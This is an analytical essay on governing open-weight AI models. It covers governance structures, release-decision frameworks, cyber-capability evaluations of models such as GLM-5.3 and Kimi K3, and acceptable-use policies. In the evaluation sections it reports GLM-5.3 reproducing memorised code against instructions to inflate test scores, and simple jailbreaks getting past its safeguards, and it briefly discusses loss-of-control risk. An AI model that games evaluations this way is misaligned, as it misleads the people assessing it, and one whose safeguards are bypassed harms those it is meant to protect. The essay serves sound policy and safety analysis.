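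The Swiss AI Initiative's steering committee sets strategy, allocates resources and appoints the scientific leads. The initiative's *Organization* lists six voting members, three professors from each of two universities, and gives the universities equal voting power. Both universities answer to a board whose members the Swiss government appoints, so voters can influence the people in charge, but only through several steps.

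CSCS granted time on its computers, as *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges, but has only a non-voting observer on the committee. However, CSCS is part of ETH Zurich, according to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), and ETH Zurich has half the votes.

Swisscom (2025), the telecommunications company that is the initiative's strategic partner, promises that outsiders can inspect any part of the training process, which is much more than most open-weight companies offer. A critic can find out what data went into the model and how the developers filtered it, but not necessarily why the committee chose that approach or who objected. The equal votes are also a formal rule, and do not show how the professors settle a disagreement.

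Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. There is little reason to blame the committee, because the project honours requests to keep material out of its training data and probably has far less money than the leading companies. But these weaknesses are a warning for anyone who hopes that a public laboratory will build the first open AGI, because governing a model well has a limited effect on how AI develops if few people choose that model.

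### Foundations

An established way to reduce one company's control over an open-source project is to give the project to a foundation. In 2022, Meta donated PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks, to the Linux Foundation. Under the formal rules of the new PyTorch Foundation, companies that pay for the highest level of membership appoint representatives to a governing board, which handles business matters such as the budget. Maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals, make the technical decisions, so a company is not supposed to be able to buy changes to the code.

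EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began as an online community, provides better evidence of practice. One member told Linåker and colleagues that the core team values suggestions but makes the decisions about the group's two main software libraries, because dozens of organisations depend on one and thousands on the other. The group lets volunteers start and lead other projects. This division seems sensible, since a careless change to a widely used library affects many people who had no part in it.

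PyTorch contributors can write code on ordinary computers, but a foundation that wanted to direct an AGI project would need someone to pay for the enormous cluster required to train a leading model. Linåker and colleagues observe that partners and donors already have "soft power" over research institutes that build open models. This influence would presumably grow with the cost of training.

### Decentralised networks

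Some projects try to do without a central owner. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people vote on proposals using digital tokens, and those who own more tokens usually have more votes. In March 2024, SingularityNET, a project for building AI services on blockchains, and two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, announced the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) quotes the alliance's ambition to become the world's largest independent, open-source foundation for AI research.

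The ASI Alliance's *Governance* page describes a transparent system of token voting in which each member project also keeps its own rules, but the founders held much of the initial power. They announced who would sit on the governing council before token holders voted on the merger, and all four people they named were leaders of the founding projects. In Fetch.ai's part of the vote, if people had pledged tokens to one of the network's operators and didn't vote themselves, their votes automatically followed the operator's.

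The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that in October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the alliance and resigned its membership, "effective immediately". Token holders had approved the merger, but the foundation took Ocean Protocol, one of the three founding projects, out of the alliance by announcement alone.

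Experience with DAOs in general is not encouraging. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes the crypto investor Ali Yahya as saying that the field had spent ten years learning "the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, lists capture by the wealthy, low turnout and the use of code in place of accountable judgement as known failures.

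A public record of votes is an advantage over a company's closed board meetings. But deciding whether a powerful model is safe to publish is very different from voting on a network upgrade, because it takes expertise and sometimes secrecy about the dangers. If thousands of anonymous token holders approved a disastrous release, a court might have no one to question except the people who wrote the proposal.

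### Ostrom's principles and what copying does to them

BigScience and the token networks both try to have a community govern something that its members share. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that many communities had limited their members' use of a shared resource for centuries without selling it or handing it to the state. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people will ruin a shared pasture, because each herder gains the full benefit of an extra animal while everyone shares the damage. Ostrom found that he had described a pasture without rules. In 1990 she identified eight principles that the long-lasting communities tended to follow.

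Garrido-Merchán restates these principles for AI in a taxonomy that crosses them with five things a community might share: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests) and energy. BLOOM is his main example of a shared model. Here are the principles applied to BigScience, with the effect of publishing the weights:

| Principle | BigScience in practice | Once anyone can copy the weights |
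|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Registered members and a fixed grant of computer time | Fails, because anyone can become a user |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they give | Volunteers gave unpaid work and shared in the results | Fails, because users need give nothing back |
| People whom the rules affect can help change them | Consensus, with Hugging Face having the last word | Works for the next version, but does not bind people who hold copies |
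| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Open documents and public discussion of the code | Fails for private use |
| Penalties that rise with the seriousness of a breach | Few options short of excluding someone | Fails, because nobody can take a copy away |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Regular meetings of the chairs | Works only for people who still want to take part |
| Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise | Public support, but no legal entity | Unaffected |
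| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Working groups within one project | Works inside the project; outside copies belong to no group |

Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM as strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. The rating for collective choice seems generous, since Hugging Face had the final say. He finds that penalties are among the least developed parts of shared AI everywhere, which fits the BigScience case.

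One person's copy of the weights leaves everyone else's intact, so Hardin's problem does not arise for them. Garrido-Merchán replies that the work of supporting a model can still be in short supply. Somebody has to document the data, host the files and keep the tests up to date, and large companies can benefit from this work without contributing. That is a good reason to apply Ostrom's principles to computing time, data and maintenance, which a community can still ration after it publishes a model.

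Ostrom's principles do less to prevent misuse. The fishers she studied made rules to stop one another from overfishing. The worry about a powerful open model is that its users will harm other people, who may never have heard of the project. A community could follow all eight principles and still publish something dangerous to everyone outside it, unless it gave outsiders some say before publishing.

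### Forking

Forking a project means copying it and continuing separately under different leadership. The right to fork restrains leaders of open-source software projects because they know that contributors can take the code and leave if leaders ignore them or try to exploit them.

The threat of a fork is weaker for AI models. People who fork a model get the finished weights, but not the computers that trained it, and often not the data. They can maintain the current version but may be unable to build a successor. People who forked Apertus would start with much more, because the project also documents its data and methods, but they would still need a supercomputer. Competitors are probably a greater threat than forks to the developer of an ordinary open-weight model. Research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that people on Hugging Face use a new model intensively and then move on to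 a newer one.

Forking also lets people escape a project's rules. Whoever removed the safeguards from the hospital attacker's model used the same freedom as a dissident who forks a badly run project. Anyone with a copy of BLOOM could ignore BigScience's charter, however long its members had debated it. A licence can attach conditions to copies, as BLOOM's does, but someone has to enforce them.

For today's models, the benefits of the freedom to fork seem to outweigh the risks in most cases, since forking gives users some protection against a developer that changes its terms or loses interest. That would change if a single modified copy could cause a catastrophe. Forking would still be as useful a protection against bad leaders, but letting anyone leave the rules behind would be far more dangerous.

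### Whoever owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that many nominally open AI systems are closed in substance, and that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. As Garrido-Merchán summarizes it, a developer that publishes a model's weights but keeps its data secret, and trained it on computers only the developer controls, has shared a product without sharing the ability to make or challenge it. He counts this as openwashing, which he considers the most important way shared AI can fail. Openwashing usually involves a misleading label, but this criticism also applies to accurately labeled releases, because the company can still make every decision about the next model alone.

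Computing power is easy to control because its owner can measure it and deny it to others, and because very few firms make the most advanced chips. Garrido-Merchán also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Developers scored worst on data, labour and computing power, even when they scored well on access to the finished model.

Public supercomputers address part of the problem, because BigScience and Apertus could do their main training runs without asking a technology company for computing time. But the bodies that run these machines choose which projects get to use them. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about the public computing programmes of the United States and the European Union, where administrators, rather than the researchers who use the machines, decide who is eligible. Each chosen project also has its own hierarchy. In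 BigScience, volunteers could discuss the model's design at length, but only Hugging Face could talk to the people running the computer.

The criticism is stronger as a claim about who directs future development than as a claim that open weights change nothing. Open weights make customers and researchers less dependent on the developer, even if they give neither group a say in what it builds next. If each generation costs more to train, the gap between using a model and directing its development will widen.

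### Regulated source

*Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy*, a short forum post, proposes a compromise called "regulated source". A public body would set standards for organisations that want to work with advanced AI. It could require developers to share their code and other knowledge with every organisation that met the standards, and with nobody else. This would keep dangerous systems from reckless users and prevent any single company from keeping the technology to itself. Developers would also have less reason to race, since they would have to share what they gained by winning.

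The post compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. But it notes that, as far as its author knows, the agency cannot make a private developer share technology. It also raises the possibility that the idea is missing from the debate because others have already noticed a flaw in it.

One likely flaw is that every approved organisation would be another place from which someone could steal the weights, and a single theft would amount to an unapproved open release. The regulator would also become very powerful, because it would decide who could take part in AI development. And companies might invest less if they had to hand the results to their rivals.

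The main benefit for accountability is that the regulator would know who held each authorised copy. It could question the holders and threaten to withdraw their access to later versions, which would make Ostrom's principles much easier to apply than when anyone can download a model. However, independent researchers and small communities would again need permission, and the model would not be open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

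### Open Global Investment

In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, "open" refers to who may own the developer. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and the weights could stay secret. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. In an illustrative version, some shares carry one vote, others 10, and founders' shares 1,000. No single foreign country may own more than perhaps 20% of the company. Bostrom considers this arrangement close to how things already work, and says he does not have very high confidence in the proposal.

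His main argument is that property rights are old and well tested, so they may hold up better under AGI than an institution invented for the purpose. Foreign rivals with a stake in the company would also have somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it.

Bostrom also argues that global share ownership is fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If the US government owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, 95.8% of humanity would have none, and the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it would be 0.90 to 0.92 under global share ownership, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so.

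This comparison is more informative about money than about control. If founders owned 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and the public owned the other 99%, with one vote per share, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders would have good reason to negotiate for similar numbers.

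Readers raised other objections when the forum LessWrong republished the paper in August 2025:

- One thought it unfair to legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in that reader's view had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains heavily, as long as they stopped short of confiscation.
- Another feared that executives would steer AGI towards their own interests, at the expense of the public and even of other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, and asked for a reason to think companies worse.
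- A third pointed out that private individuals can hardly buy significant stakes in most AGI companies, and wanted the law to require them to list on a stock exchange.
- A fourth doubted that China's property laws would protect foreign investors. Bostrom said this made a Chinese version less likely, rather than less desirable. Since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, it is a serious practical limit.

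Bostrom's strongest point for accountability is that his model has two vetoes. The company can decline to build or deploy a system that it thinks too risky, and the host government can forbid one that the company wants. A project run by the government has only one veto. An open-weight developer could adopt the same arrangement as Bostrom's company, provided that both vetoes came before publication. But people who had bought shares to profit from AGI would have little reason to let the company give the weights away, so a developer whose shares anyone can buy may well keep its weights private.

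## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Once the weights are published, it is too late to use either of Bostrom's two vetoes, and too late for the developer to retrain the model, limit who uses it or abandon it. Governments can sometimes stop a release, but the developer usually decides, so anyone who later holds the developer to account will mostly be judging its decision to publish.

A careful developer would take six steps:

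1. Set the level of risk at which it will not publish.
2. Test what the model can do after a capable adapter has changed it.
3. Compare the results with what people can already do using other models and tools.
4. Choose a release channel, which means deciding who gets access first and in what form.
5. Record the reasons.
6. Have outsiders check them.

The limit comes first because a developer that has already seen its test results will be tempted to set the limit just above them.

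*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers most of this procedure. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, wrote it with Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models, and it came out in November 2026. Z.ai therefore helped write rules by which others may judge it, which is a reason to read the framework critically. However, Z.ai will also find it harder to dismiss a complaint that it broke those rules.

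### Setting the limit

The framework takes its limits from a companion document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. To judge how close an open model comes to these lines, a developer considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model. Anyone can put an open model into a hospital, a bank or a private project, with or without oversight.
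- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published, from skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose money and expertise match the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. This depends on things like the state of its computer security and whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for.

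The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, once defences have improved. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but an open model reaches every society at once, so a developer would presumably have to consider the least resilient ones.

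Tse and colleagues conclude that the limit on ability should be lower for an open model than for a closed one. A skill may be tolerable in a service that the developer monitors but too dangerous in a file that anyone can download. The developer also cannot count on most users lacking the expertise to remove safeguards, because one professional team can remove them and share the result with everyone else.

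This reasoning is sound, but the framework puts no numbers on any of the four dimensions and relies on holistic judgement instead. Two developers could honestly disagree about whether the same model was over the limit, and it would be hard to catch a developer that was being dishonest. A developer could fix this by adding its own figures, for example by promising not to publish any model that can complete more than a certain number of simulated attacks after hostile fine-tuning.

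The framework also leaves out loss-of-control risk, the risk that an AI system acts in ways that nobody can stop. Tse and colleagues say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. The red lines in the companion document do cover loss of control, so a model that crossed one should still not be published. But the framework does not analyze how openness changes the risk. Openness seems likely to change it a great deal, because a developer could switch off a closed model that misbehaved, whereas nobody could switch off every copy of an open one. The omission probably makes little difference for today's models, but it would be a serious gap in a procedure for deciding whether to publish AGI.

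### Testing the model as others could change it

Testing a model with its refusals removed is not enough, because someone who changes the weights may also make the model more capable. Tse and colleagues therefore want the developer to fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers adapted the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives some of the results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models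 came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By Zhang's account, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

OpenAI published the model anyway. The decision is easier to understand given that anyone could already download models with similar scores. If no comparable open model had existed, a gap of only 1.2 points from the company's best closed model would have been a strong reason not to publish.

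Zhang argues that a developer should also specify, before testing, what kind of attacker it will imitate. The proposal describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A test that imitates a novice working for a weekend gives little idea of what a funded team could do in a year. Zhang compares the proposal to medical researchers registering their analysis plan before a trial. A regulator or court could also use the specification to see whether the developer had chosen a weak attacker to get a reassuring answer.

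Even a well-planned test can measure the wrong thing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model got some help from code it remembered from training. Its score may therefore have overstated its skill at finding flaws in unfamiliar code. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had told it not to.

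An overstated score might lead a developer to hold back a fairly harmless model. Missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake, and no amount of testing can rule it out. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Comparing the model with what people already have

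The usual answer to this problem is to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that the debate should focus on this risk. If criminals can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, publishing another model adds little risk, even if its abilities look alarming on their own. Without this comparison, a developer could withhold a model for providing information that is already available in libraries.

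The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. Z.ai's own test results for GLM-5.3 are a good illustration. They come from *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Z.ai posted with the weights, and from Baptista and Chen, who reported the launch for Reuters and gave the scores for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) |
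|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming software flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, got almost the same ExploitBench score for Kimi K3, 32%.

GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding flaws than a model people could already download, so its release added little in that respect. But GLM-5.3 was far better than either of the other open models at turning flaws into attacks. Although Mythos 5 was better still, Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted, so most attackers cannot use it. The fair comparison is with what an attacker can get without anyone checking who they are, and by that standard GLM-5.3 added a good deal.

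Another objection is that small increases add up. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Tse and colleagues cite on this point, warns that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored about 8 points more than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points more than Kimi K3, a total rise of about 30 points in one summer. If that rise had come from six releases of five points each, every developer could have said truthfully that its model added little to what was already available, and nobody would have decided that the whole increase was acceptable.

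Marginal risk is still the right measure of a single release's effect, but a developer also needs a limit that stays the same whatever its competitors release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, but a company can't reasonably be expected to take responsibility for its rivals' releases. A public body such as AISI, which already measures how far open models trail closed ones, would be better placed to track this trend.

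A related weakness is that the framework sets scrutiny by comparing an open model with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified testing. By Barry's figures, GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind them on cyber skills. If closed models keep improving, open models could stay that far behind and receive light scrutiny every time, even as they became much more dangerous. The first open AGI might well qualify for simplified testing, because a closed AGI would probably already exist.

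### Removing a skill before release

A developer that dislikes its test results can change the model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

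So Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported the company's statement that it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems. That is true compared with the version Moonshot could have published, but the new model scored nearly two and a half times as high as Kimi K3, which people could already download.

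Tse and colleagues rate filtering among the most durable defences for an open model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor test of that claim. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so any information about attacks in Kimi K3 presumably remained. Skill at attacks also seems closely tied to ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The most useful number for deciding whether to publish the weights would be the model's score after a capable developer had tried to restore the missing skill, and the 81% does not measure that.

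Moonshot still deserves some credit for its account of how it measured and reduced the skill, which Maier calls unusually frank for a product launch. He also observes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers at first, because Moonshot offered the model through its apps and paid interface for about eleven days before publishing the weights.

### Choosing a release channel

Under the framework, the developer uses its results to place the model in one of three zones. A green model poses a broadly acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed, and the developer can publish it with normal documentation. A yellow model is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer might release it in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or run it on its own servers while considering whether to publish the weights. A red model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends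 the release. If a model turns out to be red after publication, hosts, deployers and defenders have to limit the damage as best they can.

The yellow zone is the difficult one. Vetting users and filtering requests help only until the weights are public, so releasing a yellow model in stages merely postpones the risk unless something improves between the stages. Defenders might fix the flaws the model can find, for example, or testers might discover that it is less dangerous than they feared.

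GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of how to do this. The model card reports that the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected" during training. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The company would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

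Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously said publicly that it was delaying an open release for safety reasons. Saying so seems to be real progress, though Wagner has a stake in the matter, since his organisation published the framework with Z.ai three months later.

Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's own post of 14 August, the day it announced the delay. The post can show what Z.ai planned, but not whether it followed the plan or what the evaluations found.

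Later tests by outsiders are worrying. Irregular put the published version through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to Pogorelec, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's protections in most of their simulated tests, and concluded that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and restricts its own strongest cyber model, but Irregular's results support their conclusion.

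The delay may have given Z.ai's partners a useful head start. It does not seem to have made the published model much safer.

### How much precaution is enough

Two weeks is a short delay, and some researchers would require far more. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a tiered approach in which a developer opens a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. The developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that it could effectively reduce the risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can undo a release.

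The counterargument is that precaution should not keep open models permanently behind closed ones, because defenders need them. Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", and that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have tools as good as those of large companies. Axios cites a supporting case from the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate. The safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. If the best open model had been much weaker, Hugging Face might have had to investigate without AI help.

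That case shows that defenders benefit from having a strong open model, but not that everyone should get each new model on the same day. Publication gives the model to attackers and defenders at the same time, and Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect against all of them. Defenders also need time to install each fix. Early surveys of experts suggest that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

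Giving defenders access first can therefore provide much of the benefit with less of the risk. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to a powerful closed model from Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became widely available. But the developer chooses who gets this protection, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never hear about the scheme. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for flaws is a sensible way to reach such people without giving them the weights.

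Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned in August that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Some observers think the danger is exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article that favours open models, replied to Brockman with results from the joint American and British test of Kimi K3. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. These results are good evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 is considerably better at the same kind of task.

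The disagreement is largely about who has to prove what. If Krueger is right that tests cannot show a model to be safe, strictly requiring developers to demonstrate safety would keep every leading model closed forever. Özcan and colleagues do not want that, since they hope to make openness sustainable. A more workable rule would require the developer to show that, even after serious attempts at misuse, its model does not make any of a stated list of harms much easier to cause than it already is. If the model fails, the developer could wait to publish the weights until defenders have caught up, and say in advance how it will decide that they have.

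For a model like GLM-5.3, this would probably mean delaying release by months. Defenders can fix software, so the danger from a given level of hacking skill should decline over time. There may be no comparable remedy for a model that could help a small group start a pandemic, because developing and distributing vaccines takes much longer than updating a browser. A developer should be prepared to keep such a model closed indefinitely, even if open models then fall behind closed ones.

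### Recording the reasons

A forum can judge these choices only if the developer has written them down. The developer should record the limit, the kind of attacker the testers imitated, the models they used for comparison and all the results, including the unwelcome ones. It should also record who made the decision and any objections. Some of this would help attackers, so the developer might publish a summary and give the full version to a regulator or an auditor. Laws in the European Union and California already require some documentation from developers of advanced models.

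Current practice often falls short of this. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publish one. The model card for GLM-5.3 reports how well the model attacks software and describes Z.ai's coding and cyber tests in great detail, down to the time limits and the steps Z.ai took to stop the model from cheating. But it contains no results from the safety evaluation that caused the delay, and it does not explain why Z.ai decided that publishing the model was acceptable.

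The record also goes out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the training method, the tools a model can use or the way they release it. GLM-5.3, for example, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training alone more than doubled its ExploitBench score. A developer that relied on its safety assessment of GLM-5.2 would have missed the most important change.

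### Who checks the developer

Even a thorough record is only the developer's own account. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly accepted standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights, and no way for outsiders to verify that companies follow their own frameworks. After very little testing, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Governments and security companies often test open models after publication. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, and Irregular's results followed in October. Such tests help businesses choose a model and inform decisions about the next release, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish the model they tested. Z.ai's security partners did see GLM-5.3 before publication, but Z.ai chose those partners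 itself.

Two leading American companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

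These assessors might see things that a tester who has only the finished model cannot, such as which results worried the staff and whether managers took the warnings seriously. They are still less independent than bank examiners, because a bank cannot decide whether to have examiners or negotiate what they look at. In Bovens's terms, they can question and judge the company, but the main consequence they can impose is bad publicity.

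OpenAI has published open weights, but its assessors arrived more than a year after it released gpt-oss. It is unclear whether Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek gives any outsider comparable access to its staff and records. Tse and colleagues recommend that outsiders audit the most capable open models with full access to the weights, which would be a big improvement on testing after release. They do not propose permanent assessors inside the developer.

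Such assessors would arguably be more valuable at an open-weight developer than at Anthropic. A company can still withdraw a closed model after a critical report, but a report on an open model has to come before the weights are published if it is to influence their release. An open-weight developer that adopted OpenAI's terms could ask its assessors to delay an unfavourable report, then publish the weights before the report came out. To prevent that, the agreement would have to bar the developer from publishing the weights while the report was delayed.

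## Choosing who writes the acceptable-use rules

A developer that publishes a model also has to decide which uses, if any, to prohibit. It usually lists these prohibitions in an acceptable-use policy. A forum can then judge adapters, deployers and users against the policy, so it matters who wrote it and whose interests they had in mind.

### What the policies forbid

Kevin Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had published the weights of their main model, and counted 127 different prohibited uses. All 30 policies banned illegal content, 26 named misinformation or disinformation, and 21 named harm to children, but only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers care more about political and reputational risk than about harm. The comparison may be a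 little unfair, since a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse images.

A model card, the page that describes a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but Klyman points out that it is not an enforceable contract. Developers make a use policy binding by including it in a licence or their terms of service.

The policies for three popular families of open models differ considerably. The table uses Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Alibaba's *Usage Policy*. Alibaba's policy covers all of its open models, and the company's *Model Governance* repeats much of it in a list of prohibited uses of Qwen.

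| | Llama 4 (Meta) | Gemma, before version 4 (Google) | Qwen (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans guns, illegal weapons and weapon development | Does not name weapons, but bans help with getting illegal goods | Bans creating, distributing or promoting weapons |
| Surveillance | Does not name it, but bans espionage and collecting private information without a legal right | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Bans surveillance and facial recognition without explicit consent |
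| Sexual content | Bans solicitation, sexual violence and child exploitation, but not explicit content about adults in general | Bans explicit content, except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes | Bans explicit content and lists no exceptions |
| Military use | Bans it | Does not mention it | Does not mention it |

An army that used Llama 4 to plan its supply convoys would break Meta's policy, but it could use Gemma or Qwen for the same job. A writer of erotic fiction could use Llama, or Gemma if the work counted as art, but not Qwen.

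Some prohibitions also cover far more than their authors probably intended. Meta's policies for Llama 2 and Llama 4 both ban uses related to operating heavy machinery, among other activities that could injure people. Klyman notes that a robotics company could plausibly break this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. A ban on content about illegal drugs can hinder services that try to make drug use less dangerous.

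Meta has made exceptions to its ban on military use. In late 2024, TechRadar reported that the company was offering Llama to US government agencies and their contractors, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin, for national security work. The ban stayed in the policy for Llama 4, so someone who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that Lockheed Martin was breaking it. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies, researchers and others who want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose to send it a detailed request. There may be good reasons for these exceptions, but Meta both writes the rule and decides who is exempt from it.

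### How many models have a policy

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% (106 models) had an acceptable-use policy.

The last figure depends heavily on how Qwen is treated, since it made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's policy, because neither Qwen's model cards nor its licences refer to it. Counting it would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since someone who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists.

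Chae and colleagues found that more popular models were not more fully documented, even though more people depend on them. Safety documentation varied by developer, and Meta and Google wrote more of it than Alibaba did. The study measured documentation by counting relevant keywords, a crude method. Its sample also includes old models, such as Meta's OPT from 2022, so the results are better evidence about common practice than about the strongest models.

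### The conflict with permissive licences

Developers had released 61.4% of the 500 models under permissive licences, which let people use, change and share a model on a few simple conditions, such as keeping the original notices. Apache 2.0 was the most common, with 223 models, followed by the MIT licence with 63.

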